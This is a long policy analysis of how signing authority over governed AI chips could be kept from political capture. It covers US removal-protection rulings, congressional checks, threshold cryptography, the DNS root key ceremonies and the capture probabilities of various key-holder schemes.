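Gizmodo reported in October 2026 that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can't give such a body legal powers that Congress never granted, but he can have it tell the Commerce Department how to use the department's existing powers.

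Congress may soon take back some of this discretion through the AI OVERWATCH Act, which negotiators cleared for the annual defense bill along with the Chip Security Act. The OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The older H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review. Under the version introduced in the House, the department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution in that time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in January by 42 votes to 2. As of November the White House had added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill, according to *US lawmakers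 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

The notice rule would let Congress stop a license that the administration wants to grant. That would do little against domestic capture, because someone who had captured the licensing authority and wanted to hurt an American developer would withhold a license.

### What the Supreme Court decided

For-cause protection limits the reasons for which a president may fire an official. Congress gave it to the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, without citing any of these reasons. After Humphrey died, the Supreme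 Court sided with his estate in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with similar protection.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

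Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to dismiss the people who act for him. In Roberts's account, the First Congress accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court, and Roberts considered all of this fully executive power.

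A chip regulator would write rulesets, decide license applications, and need some way to pursue violators, so it would fail the same test. Roberts listed the Commerce Department among the bodies that Congress could "commandeer" if Slaughter's argument prevailed.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. She thought some decisions should not depend on "who is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". The problem with chip licenses is largely this kind of favoritism. Roberts mostly didn't dispute the danger, but answered that officials who escape the president's control tend to fall under Congress's instead.

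The most awkward consequence for chip policy is that an agency can keep its powers after a court strikes down its protection from presidential control. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had cut out only the invalid clause. If Congress agreed to compulsory governed chips only because a protected commission would hold the keys, a court could later remove the protection, leaving the president in control of both the commission and the keys.

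Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried that Congress might never have delegated so much power to existing agencies had it known that presidents would control them. A president could now coordinate several agencies against a business he disliked, so that a company that survived one agency's investigation faced a hostile rule from another. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but a president can veto an attempt to take it back, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both chambers.

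Lawmakers could guard against this by writing a fallback into the chip law. If a court struck down the commission's protection, the commission would lose its power to tighten rules, and the chips would return to a baseline ruleset. Courts usually respect clauses that tie the parts of a law together. A fallback built into the hardware before any lawsuit would be more reliable.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

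On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a majority of five U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She was the first governor a president had tried to fire in the Fed's 111 years.

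The ruling was partly about procedure. Trump had posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!", and the government argued halfheartedly that this gave her notice. Roberts held that she was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for doing so. He also set a substantial threshold for "cause", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise any misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would vote knowing that. He didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again with a proper hearing.

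People who hold signing keys would face the same threat. A faction that couldn't fire a signer for refusing an update might search the signer's tax returns for another reason. If a chip law could lawfully include for-cause protection, *Cook* would be a good guide to drafting it, because the details of notice and evidence kept Cook in her job.

The constitutional part of the ruling is much less useful. The majority upheld the governors' protection because the Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which presidents did not control. Congress could give a chip board the Fed's structure, with fourteen-year staggered terms, a budget outside congressional control and some decisions shared with representatives of private institutions, but the board would have no comparable historical precedent.

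Congress could not easily give update authority to the Fed either. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and a limit on training runs seems very far removed from monetary policy.

Justice Elena Kagan objected to the Fed's special treatment in 2025, when the Court first signaled it. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025) quotes her view that the Fed's independence rests on the "same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of the other agencies. If she is right, the exception covers only the Fed and rests on no principle that a chip board could also invoke. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that even the Fed's position leaves questions open, such as how much executive power it may exercise while the president can't fire its governors at will.

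### Judges, auditors and civil servants

Putting judges on a key-holding board would probably not make the board independent. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure under the Constitution, and the Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court from removal. But the Mint Board of 1792 included the Chief Justice, and Roberts argued that the president could have removed him from the board, though not from the Court. By the same reasoning, a president could remove a judge from a chip board.

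Judges could more safely take a role that resembles their normal work, ruling on disputes between the licensing office and chip owners. A statute could require the office to get a court order before it refuses or suspends a renewal, roughly as police need a warrant. The chips would keep running until the court ruled, so the burden of delay would fall on the government instead of on an owner suing after the fact.

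Judges may still approve nearly every request. The court that authorizes foreign intelligence surveillance turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change others. It hears only the government's side. A chip owner who knew of the application and could argue against it would have a better chance of blocking it.

Congress has more freedom to make a body independent if that body can't sign anything. The majority in *Slaughter* repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress in its own work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, already has powers of the second kind, and the president can't fire its head. An auditor with a right to see every update, license decision and extension could catch the secret extension of an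 old ruleset. But it could only report the extension, and someone in power would have to act on the report.

The law is unsettled for staff below an agency's leadership. Jones Day says *Slaughter* doesn't directly address protections for lower-ranking officers and civil servants but makes it possible to challenge them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". An engineer in a licensing office can probably still refuse an unlawful order without immediately losing her job. But Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moves tens of thousands more positions that involve making or advising on policy into a category without normal civil service protection. An official who decides which companies get licenses would be an obvious candidate for that category.

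### Private key holders and states

Congress could try to keep the keys from the president by giving them to a nonprofit organization, since Article II restricts presidents and their subordinates, not private foundations. But a law forcing everyone's chips to obey the foundation would give it government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the smaller ones. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decisions. A nonprofit key holder would therefore be lawful if a government agency could overrule it, but after *Slaughter* the president controls that agency.

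Companies could also adopt a nonprofit's keys without a statute, but they would then face antitrust risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had refused its seal of approval and that utilities wouldn't supply gas to burners without one. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead as a possible conspiracy to restrain trade. A consortium that refused to renew a rival's operating licenses would look rather similar, so even honest refusals would carry legal risk. A nonprofit would also need money, and its likely donors are chip makers and AI laboratories.

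State governments are the most independent of a president. He can't fire a governor, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. If a chip law invited several states to hold keys, they could refuse to sign updates. But the Court also warned in *Printz* that Congress could weaken the presidency by having state officers execute federal laws, and a state veto over federal updates would be open to challenge on that ground. States might instead set their own rules for data centers on their territory, though Congress could override them. The FRONTIER Act, a House draft on AI model safety, would leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective as the federal minimum, according to Kasanmascheff. The drawback of state control is fragmentation, since a company with data centers in six states might need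 the goodwill of six governors, who could also favor allies or punish enemies.

### A vote in Congress

Congress can't give the keys to its own leaders or appoint the people who hold them, because it may not execute the laws it writes. It also can't cancel an agency's decision by a vote of one chamber. Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, won permission to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives voted to take it away. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such an act must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it. Over the previous fifty years or so, Congress had written nearly 300 legislative veto provisions into law. In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited the case to show that long practice doesn't make an unconstitutional arrangement valid.

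The AI OVERWATCH Act complies with *Chadha* by using a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. This makes it a weak check, because a president who wants a license to go through can veto the resolution, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto if everyone votes. Trump vetoed all three resolutions that Congress passed in 2019 against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. House committee members were nearly unanimous about chips for China, so Congress might sometimes override a veto on that issue. Senators would be much less united about a domestic company that one party liked.

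Congress would have far more control if a statute let a stricter ruleset take effect only after both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it. Either chamber could then stop an abusive rule by doing nothing. Article II would be no obstacle, since this is how Congress makes laws.

The difficulty with requiring congressional approval is speed. If every ruleset lasted three months, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, Congress would have to vote at least four times a year, and one missed vote could lock the chips. Requiring a vote only for tighter rules, and extending the current rules automatically, would remove that danger, but an urgent safety restriction might then wait for months. A sensible compromise would be to allow emergency rules that expire after, say, thirty days unless Congress confirms them, although anyone who had captured the update authority would certainly claim an emergency.

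Congress can also be slow to correct its own mistakes. In 1998, it voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions under export law, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. Congress didn't return the authority to loosen those controls to the president until January 2013.

| Who would hold or check the keys | Could it issue binding updates under current US law? | How a captor would get around it |
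|---|---|---|
| Commission with for-cause protection | Yes, but the protection would probably fall | Fire the members |
| Board modeled on the Fed | Probably the same, for lack of a historical tradition | Fire the members, or find a pretext |
| Judges who must approve refusals | No, but they could block a refusal | Delay the paperwork without formally refusing |
| Independent auditor | No | Ignore its reports |
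| Nonprofit organization | Only if an agency can overrule it | Control the agency or the funding |
| Congress, approving each stricter rule | Yes, with the president's signature or over a veto | Win both chambers, or use the emergency exception |
| States | Uncertain | Override them with federal law |

### Independent regulators outside the United States

European Union law requires some regulators to be independent. National data protection authorities, for example, must act with "complete independence". In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its states supervised the data protection authorities that monitored private companies, even though nobody had proved any interference. A European chip regulator could have similar legal protection, which an American one can't.

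Legal protection for an agency's independence can come too late, as it did in Hungary. Parliament replaced the data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended his six-year term at the start of 2012, almost three years early. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law. By then he had been out of office for more than two years, and the new authority kept working under a different head. A government willing to lose in court eventually could control the keys for two years in the same way.

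Britain relies more on custom to protect its regulators' independence. Ministers gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 and have mostly left it alone. But in January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the competition authority. They replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, while the authority was investigating the cloud market, where Amazon is a leader. Companies and their rivals probably concluded that ministers could influence the authority, even though pro-growth regulation is a legitimate aim for an elected government and chairs don't decide individual cases alone.

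### Does formal independence work?

The best-studied regulators are central banks. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries in 1992 and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Legal protection seems to help most where governments already obey the law, and least where capture is most likely. Inflation is also easier to monitor than chip licensing, because anyone can measure it every month.

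The American experience is similar. Some agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, never had a written removal protection, and Gorsuch notes that this generally made no difference to their independence until now. Presidents respected the custom. But insulation from the president doesn't stop officials from pressuring businesses they dislike. In 2025 the chairman of the FCC, which has a bipartisan commission, publicly threatened broadcasters with further regulatory work over a late-night host's remarks. The FDIC, which also has its own board, pressed the Ohio bank over payday lending.

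The remaining, more limited case for independence is that protected officials who disagree can stay in office and object in public, which gives journalists and courts information they can use. Slaughter's firing ended this kind of dissent at the FTC, which now has two commissioners.

### The case against insulation

Even if the Court had ruled the other way, giving officials protected from removal control of the country's AI chips would be a worrying concentration of power. They could decide which companies may train large models and on what terms, and voters couldn't remove them. Roberts's argument about accountability is strongest here. When a president's appointee misuses a power, voters know whom to blame at the next election. A board with fourteen-year terms could block the AI policy of one elected government after another.

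Long terms slow a bad administration's capture of an agency, but they slow a good administration's reforms just as much. The FTC's five seats turned over every seven years, so a president would fill about three in a four-year term, enough for a majority. One of the Fed's seven seats opens every two years, so a president needs eight years to appoint a majority of four, unless some governors leave early. Long terms are also a poor fit for a fast-moving field. A member who joined a chip board for fourteen years in 2012 would have taken office before almost any government had an AI policy.

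Industry could capture an insulated board too. Its members would need technical knowledge, which is mostly found in the laboratories and chip companies, and they would meet those companies every week. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey, whose firing led to the legal basis for independent agencies, got his job at the FTC through party loyalty and perhaps his links to the lumber industry, which the agency had investigated.

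Sotomayor replies that elected officials have too strong an interest in who gets favors. Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different decisions. How much computation a training run may use without a safety test is a political choice that should change when voters change their minds, but whether one company's renewal goes through this week should not be an election issue. A chip law could therefore leave general limits to Congress and keep the president's appointees out of individual renewals, either by having a court handle them or by making them automatic.

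Gorsuch's own remedy is for courts to make Congress write the important rules itself instead of delegating them. For chips, the statute would have to set the threshold, the exemptions and the permitted reasons for refusing a license. Such a statute would be clumsy, and parts of it would be out of date within a year or two, but whoever held the keys would have much less power to sell favorable treatment.

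## Can signing power be divided so that no one can act alone?

Under current American law, a president can probably remove whoever holds the signing keys. Cryptography offers another kind of protection by splitting a key among several people so that none of them can sign alone. How well this works depends mostly on who the holders are and who chose them. Splitting a key also creates a new danger, because holders who can't sign alone may still be able to stop everyone else from signing.

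### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method, secret sharing, in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The dealer gives each holder the line's height at x equal to their own number, modulo 11 (the remainder after dividing by 11). Holder 1 gets 10, holder 2 gets 2 (13 − 11), and holder 3 gets 5 (16 − 11).

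Holders 1 and 3 can now reconstruct the line. The height changes by 5 − 10 = −5 from holder 1 to holder 3, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows only the number 10. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that share with exactly one slope, so holder 1 can't rule out any of them.

A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. If five of seven holders must cooperate, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree four and gives each holder one point on it. Real keys are numbers with more than 70 digits.

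Secret sharing alone protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign anything, the holders have to rebuild the key on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could keep a copy.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature removes that moment of exposure. The Schnorr signature, a common type, contains a number z = r + c × s, where s is the secret key, r is a random number the signer uses only once, and c is a number computed partly from the message. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, each holder can compute a piece of z from their own share.

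In the example, let c = 4. The key is 7, so its contribution to the signature is 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights of 7 and 5, which depend only on who is taking part. Holder 1 computes 7 × 10 × 4 = 280, or 5 modulo 11. Holder 3 computes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, or 1 modulo 11. These results add up to 6, the key's contribution, without anyone computing the key itself.

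In practice each holder also adds random numbers to their piece of the signature, so that it doesn't reveal their share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies how to do this safely. In the first round, the holders publish commitments to their random numbers. In the second, each holder produces a piece of the signature, and a coordinator who holds no secrets adds the pieces together.

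The result looks exactly like a signature from one person, so a chip needs to store only one public key. But the finished signature doesn't show which five of the seven holders signed, which makes capture harder to expose. A guarantee processor could instead check a separate signature from each holder who signs. Checking five signatures instead of one would take very little extra computation, so this looks like the better choice for changes to the rules.

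Someone also has to create the key. Connolly and colleagues describe a version with a trusted dealer, who generates the whole key, distributes the shares and is supposed to delete everything afterward. A dealer who secretly kept a copy could sign alone, and nobody could detect it. A government could therefore announce a seven-way split, let its own agency act as dealer, and keep the power to sign alone. Alternatively, the holders can generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

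FROST has two other weaknesses that matter for chips. A participant can stall a signing attempt by refusing to take part or by sending a faulty piece, though the coordinator can identify faulty pieces and try again with other holders. A large enough quantum computer could also break FROST, which is a concern because manufacturers would build the keys into hardware that stays in use for several years.

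### The internet's root key

The best working example of divided control is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers check that an address is genuine by following a chain of signatures that ends at this single key. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, manages the key.

A month or two before each signing, the American company Verisign drafts the file of keys to be approved and sends it to IANA, the part of ICANN that signs it, according to CircleID (2023). Verisign therefore can't sign the file it drafts. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that can destroy it if they detect interference, as a community witness explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

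IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organizations unconnected with ICANN or Verisign. Recovering the root key from backups takes five of seven shares, and each shareholder must prove once a year that their share still exists. Key ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and each covers three months of operations, about the interval that Aarne and Petrie suggest for chip rules. IANA (2026) reports that the root key had passed sixteen audits in a row without exceptions by the end of November 2025.

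So outsiders can meet every quarter for more than a decade and sign something the whole internet depends on. But the arrangement protects against secret misuse much better than against force. The crypto officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the secure facilities, and the officers hold no pieces of the root key themselves. The published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. A government that seized a facility and drilled open the boxes would probably have most of what it needed to sign. Both facilities are in the United States. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) shows an August ceremony in El Segundo, California, and an officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, describes one on the east coast.

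The root key's officers have also had little temptation to abuse their power, because they approve a routine technical file and none of them gains much by refusing. The root key's record is good evidence that divided signing is practical, but only weak evidence that it would survive a political fight.

### The two-person rule

Nuclear weapons have political stakes that the root key lacks. In the United States, the president alone can authorize their use, and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" (Brookings, 2020).

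Below the president, no one may act alone in a US nuclear launch. PolicyRisk, a wiki, states that at least two authorized people must carry out every step together, a rule that covers crews from missiles to bombers. For Minuteman III missiles, a crew's key turn casts a "launch vote", and two different votes enable a launch, according to an Air Force caption reproduced on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data.

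These people check that an order is authentic but do not decide whether it is wise. According to The Cipher Brief, an officer's belief about whether the order is legal is irrelevant except in very limited circumstances. The rule therefore guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. In the last months of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked officers to check with him before acting on a launch order, according to Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021). Nothing in the system required anyone to honor this informal request. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed adding two more people to the decision.

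A chip regulator could easily copy this rule by accident. If seven holders all work in one department, and each sees the job as confirming that the request came from the Secretary, the system will stop a thief or a disgruntled engineer but not the administration. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check messages so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Checking a ruleset means reading the source code, building the file independently and confirming that it matches the one awaiting signature. Holders would need staff and several days to do this.

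The usual reason for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that he might have only minutes before incoming missiles land. Few chip rules could be that urgent. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could break an agreement and win a decisive advantage before others could respond. They wrote that it would have to do so within perhaps hours, which they did not find particularly plausible.

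### What a captor needs to sign, and to block

If seven holders each have one share and five must sign, a captor needs five holders to issue an update but only three to block one, because the remaining four can't reach the threshold. In general, if k of n holders must sign, n − k + 1 can block an update.

Suppose, for illustration, that a captor controls each holder with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of controlling exactly five is 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8², or 0.43%, and the chance of controlling at least five is 0.47%. The chance of controlling at least three is 14.8%, more than thirty times as high. The table applies the same calculation to other thresholds.

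| Signatures needed, out of 7 | Chance the captor can sign | Holders needed to block | Chance the captor can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 7 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 42% | 6 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 5 | 0.47% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 4 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.47% | 3 | 14.8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 2 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 1 | 79% |

Raising the threshold makes it harder for a captor to sign an update but easier to block one. Adding holders lowers the chance of signing much more than the chance of blocking. With fifteen holders and a threshold of eleven, the captor's chance of signing falls to about 0.001%, but the chance of blocking is still 16%.

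The risk also accumulates. If the 20% applies independently to each four-year presidential term, over twenty years the captor has a 2.3% chance of being able to sign at some point and a 55% chance of being able to block.

The most doubtful assumption is that the holders are independent. Suppose one official appoints several holders, who do whatever that official wants, while the others remain independent, and a captor has the same 20% chance of controlling the official.

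| Holders the official appoints, out of 7 | Chance the captor can sign (5 needed) | Chance the captor can block (3 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 22% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 21% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

With five appointees, the chance that a captor can sign is at least 20%, the chance that the official is captured. That is more than forty times the figure for independent holders. The chance is slightly higher if the appointees can also be bribed or threatened one by one. If the official is the captor, as in an executive coup, it rises to 100%, and the seven shares offer no more protection than a single key held by that official.

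### What a veto is worth when rules expire

If rules stay in force until someone changes them, three captured holders can only block changes. That can be harmful, for example if a new safety limit is badly needed, but it doesn't stop anyone's chips from working.

If rules expire after ninety days, the same three people can shut down every governed chip in the country by not signing a renewal, so expiry gives them far more power even though the signing threshold hasn't changed.

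Someone who controls vacancies could block signing without persuading any key holder to refuse. A president who can remove holders could dismiss three and leave their seats empty, which has the same effect as three refusals. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members to take most actions, has several times gone months without enough members to act. If the chips' ruleset expired during a similar gap, the chips would lock down without a renewal.

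### The flexHEG configuration

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration sets different thresholds for different actions. Every approver must sign a change to the rules, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the current ones. That way, no single approver can force the rules to expire if negotiations over new ones fail.

They have large states in mind as approvers, and unanimity suits that case because a state won't accept rules that others can impose on it, and it can build its own chips if it loses confidence. They also point out that under unanimity, the most risk-tolerant approver limits how strict the rules can be. Within one country, this would let the holder closest to industry veto every new safety rule. With seven holders and the figures above, a captor has a 79% chance of controlling at least one holder and so having a veto.

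They also discuss voting, in which any k of n votes are enough to pass a rule. They suggest that a major state would want at least n − k votes so that it could block a rule alone, but it would need n − k + 1. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state with two votes could not block a rule, because the other five votes would be enough to pass it.

If an extension needs only a few signers, those few could secretly keep a favored company on the old, looser rules. The first table shows the trade-off. If any three of the seven signers can grant an extension, a captor has a 0.47% chance of being able to block one and a 14.8% chance of being able to grant one secretly. If four are needed, both chances are 3.3%.

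Besides having chips attest to their version, Aarne and Petrie offer two partial remedies. The first is to require a larger fraction of approvers for an extension, but this brings back some of the hostage problem. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third. The second, more interesting remedy is to keep each approver's key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or time-stamp everything it signs and would not produce conflicting signatures. They leave the details to further research.

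That last remedy would work only if the number of signatures needed for a new ruleset plus the number needed for an extension exceeds the number of holders. Suppose five of seven holders sign a new ruleset, and their devices will then no longer extend the old one. Only two devices could still sign an extension, so if an extension needs three signatures, nobody can extend the old rules (5 + 3 > 7). A low extension threshold can therefore be safe against secret extensions, provided the devices are secure.

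A captor could sign a long extension before agreeing to the new rules, and chips could then keep running the old rules until the extension expired. Limiting each extension to, say, thirty days would stop those chips within a month of the change.

### Who should hold the shares at home

Aarne and Petrie note that even if a state's votes were split among independent representatives, the state would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. The problem is worse in a national system, because every key holder lives under the same government. The protection from dividing signing power therefore depends on how many holders would give way to the same pressure.

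| Possible holder | Why it might refuse an abusive update | Why it might go along, or abuse its share |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | Professional staff who know the system | The president can replace their leaders |
| Nominees of both parties | Rivals watch each other | Either party can block to extract concessions |
| State governments | Governors don't owe their jobs to the president | Governors of his party may follow him |
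| Chip vendors | Reputation with foreign customers | They need export licenses, and have rivals of their own |
| Universities and engineering societies | Technical skill and a culture of publishing | Many depend on federal grants |
| Civil liberties groups | Their purpose is to resist this kind of abuse | Small budgets and their own political commitments |

A plausible board would have seven seats, one each for the department in charge, a technical standards agency, a Republican governor, a Democratic governor, the chip vendors, a university and a civil liberties group. Suppose five seats are needed to sign. The president can count on the department, the standards agency and the governor of his own party, which is enough to block. A vendor waiting for an export decision might make a fourth, and a university worried about its grants a fifth. The president would therefore need to pressure only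 two institutions to be able to sign.

Replacing the standards agency and the vendors with a second university and a retired judge would make signing harder. The president would start with two reliable seats and would need three more. Even then, one more ally would let him block. Almost any realistic set of seven will include three people whom a determined administration can influence, so it is more promising to make blocking harmless than to try to prevent it. (Whether American law would let officials whom the president can't remove veto a federal rule at all is doubtful, as the removal cases suggest.)

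Splitting the shares evenly between two parties would be the simplest defense against either one acting alone. If each party held three shares and a neutral member held the seventh, neither party could sign without the other's help, because even with the neutral share it would have only four, which is too few. But either party could also block signing, and the neutral member could not break a deadlock.

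### Which actions need many signatures

A high threshold makes sense where acting wrongly would do more harm than wrongly failing to act, and a low one where it would do less. For seven holders, a reasonable scheme might look like this.

| Action | Signatures needed | Holders needed to block | What happens if someone blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the general rules | 5 | 3 | The current rules continue |
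| Extend the current rules for 30 days | 3 | 5 | Chips lock or fall back to a baseline ruleset |
| Renew one chip's operating license | 3 | 5 | That chip stops |
| Issue a 14-day emergency restriction | 4 | 4 | The holders must use the ordinary procedure |
| Change the holders, the thresholds or the code that checks signatures | 6 | 2 | The existing arrangement stays |

Under this scheme three captured holders could stop new rules but could not turn anyone's chips off. Stopping a rival's renewals would take five.

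Renewals need fewer signatures than rule changes because refusing a renewal harms only one company and is hard to notice. The one-signature rule that Aarne and Petrie suggest for states may be too lenient domestically, since a single corrupt official could keep smuggled chips in service indefinitely. Requiring three signatures makes that harder, and someone trying to capture the system would still have under a 1% chance of cutting anyone off.

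Renewals would also come in too fast for ceremonies, since the developer in the earlier example needs about 1,111 a day. Each holder would have to run a server that signs automatically unless it has a stated reason not to, with a key kept online where hackers can reach it. The keys for changing rules can stay offline and be used four times a year, like the root key, so the two jobs need separate keys.

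The last row of the table protects all the others, because whoever can replace the signature checks can bypass every other limit. Firmware that changes those checks, including the vendor's own, therefore needs at least as many signatures as any action it controls, and the chip must enforce this below the level that ordinary updates can reach. A six-signature requirement would slow some urgent security fixes, and a vendor would reasonably object. Keeping the signature-checking code small would reduce the problem, because the code would rarely need fixing.

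### Emergencies and lost keys

Someone might discover a dangerous flaw in a widely used model and want to restrict the model the same day. Four signatures would be enough under the scheme above, and the restriction would lapse after fourteen days unless five holders confirmed it. Holders could abuse this power by declaring one emergency after another, so the chip could reject a second emergency order within ninety days of the first. Someone who controlled only four holders could then restrict chips at most about a sixth of the time.

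Emergencies can also keep the holders from meeting. In 2021 the pandemic forced ICANN to replace in-person ceremonies with remote attendance, according to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA's policy lets the operators prepare signatures further in advance if they have reason to doubt that they can hold the next ceremony. The signatures stay in storage until shortly before they are needed, and the executives of both operators must approve. Holders of chip keys could store extensions the same way, but a favored company would want to steal a signed extension of the old rules. A baseline ruleset would be a safer fallback, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very challenging to build into early versions, so the first governed chips would probably depend on extensions the most.

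Shares also get lost. If signing takes five of seven shares, losing three means nobody can sign again unless someone kept a backup of the whole key. Suppose each share has a 2% chance of disappearing in a given year. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that at least three are gone is 2.3%. If the holders take an inventory every year and replace missing shares at once, as the root key's managers do, the chance over five years is about 0.13%.

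Replacing the key itself is slower. ICANN generated its newest root key in 2024 and published it in January 2025, but began signing with it only on 11 October 2026. Some systems had trouble after the switch, and ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN postponed the first such replacement by a year because data suggested that some operators weren't ready. Wessels and Arends say that a key made in 2023 never entered service because the hardware protecting it was about to lose its manufacturer's support.

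Replacing key holders without their consent would be harder for chips than for DNS. The operator of a DNS server can install a new root key by hand. A governed chip is supposed to prevent its owner from doing that, so it will accept new holders only if the old ones sign. If captors get hold of six shares in the scheme above, no court, election or new law can end their control over chips already in use unless they sign the change. The only remedy would be to replace or physically modify the chips.

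### Orders to sign

A government may not need to capture the key holders if it can lawfully order them to sign. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over its private encryption key. Its owner first supplied the key as a printout in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he delivered a usable copy. He then closed the service. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, which would have meant writing and signing special software. Apple resisted, and the Justice Department dropped the case when it found another way in, so American courts have never settled how far the government can go in forcing a company to sign code.

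If the key were split among seven people and any five had to sign, the government would need five orders instead of one, and five people would have a chance to object. But if all seven lived in one country, a single court could issue all the orders, or an emergency law could compel them without a court.

Moving enough shares abroad to prevent a compelled signature would also give the foreign holders a veto over lawful rules. If five of seven holders must sign, moving two abroad still leaves enough at home to sign. Moving three abroad would prevent the home government from compelling a signature, but those three could also block a lawful rule by refusing to sign. Few legislatures would accept that for rule changes. It would be easier to defend if the foreign holders could only block changes to the list of holders, since a veto would then leave the current list in place.

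Legal compulsion can also help the victim. A developer whose renewals had stopped would want a judge to order holders to sign, and under the proposed scheme only three of them would need to comply. But holders beyond the reach of any court could ignore that order too.

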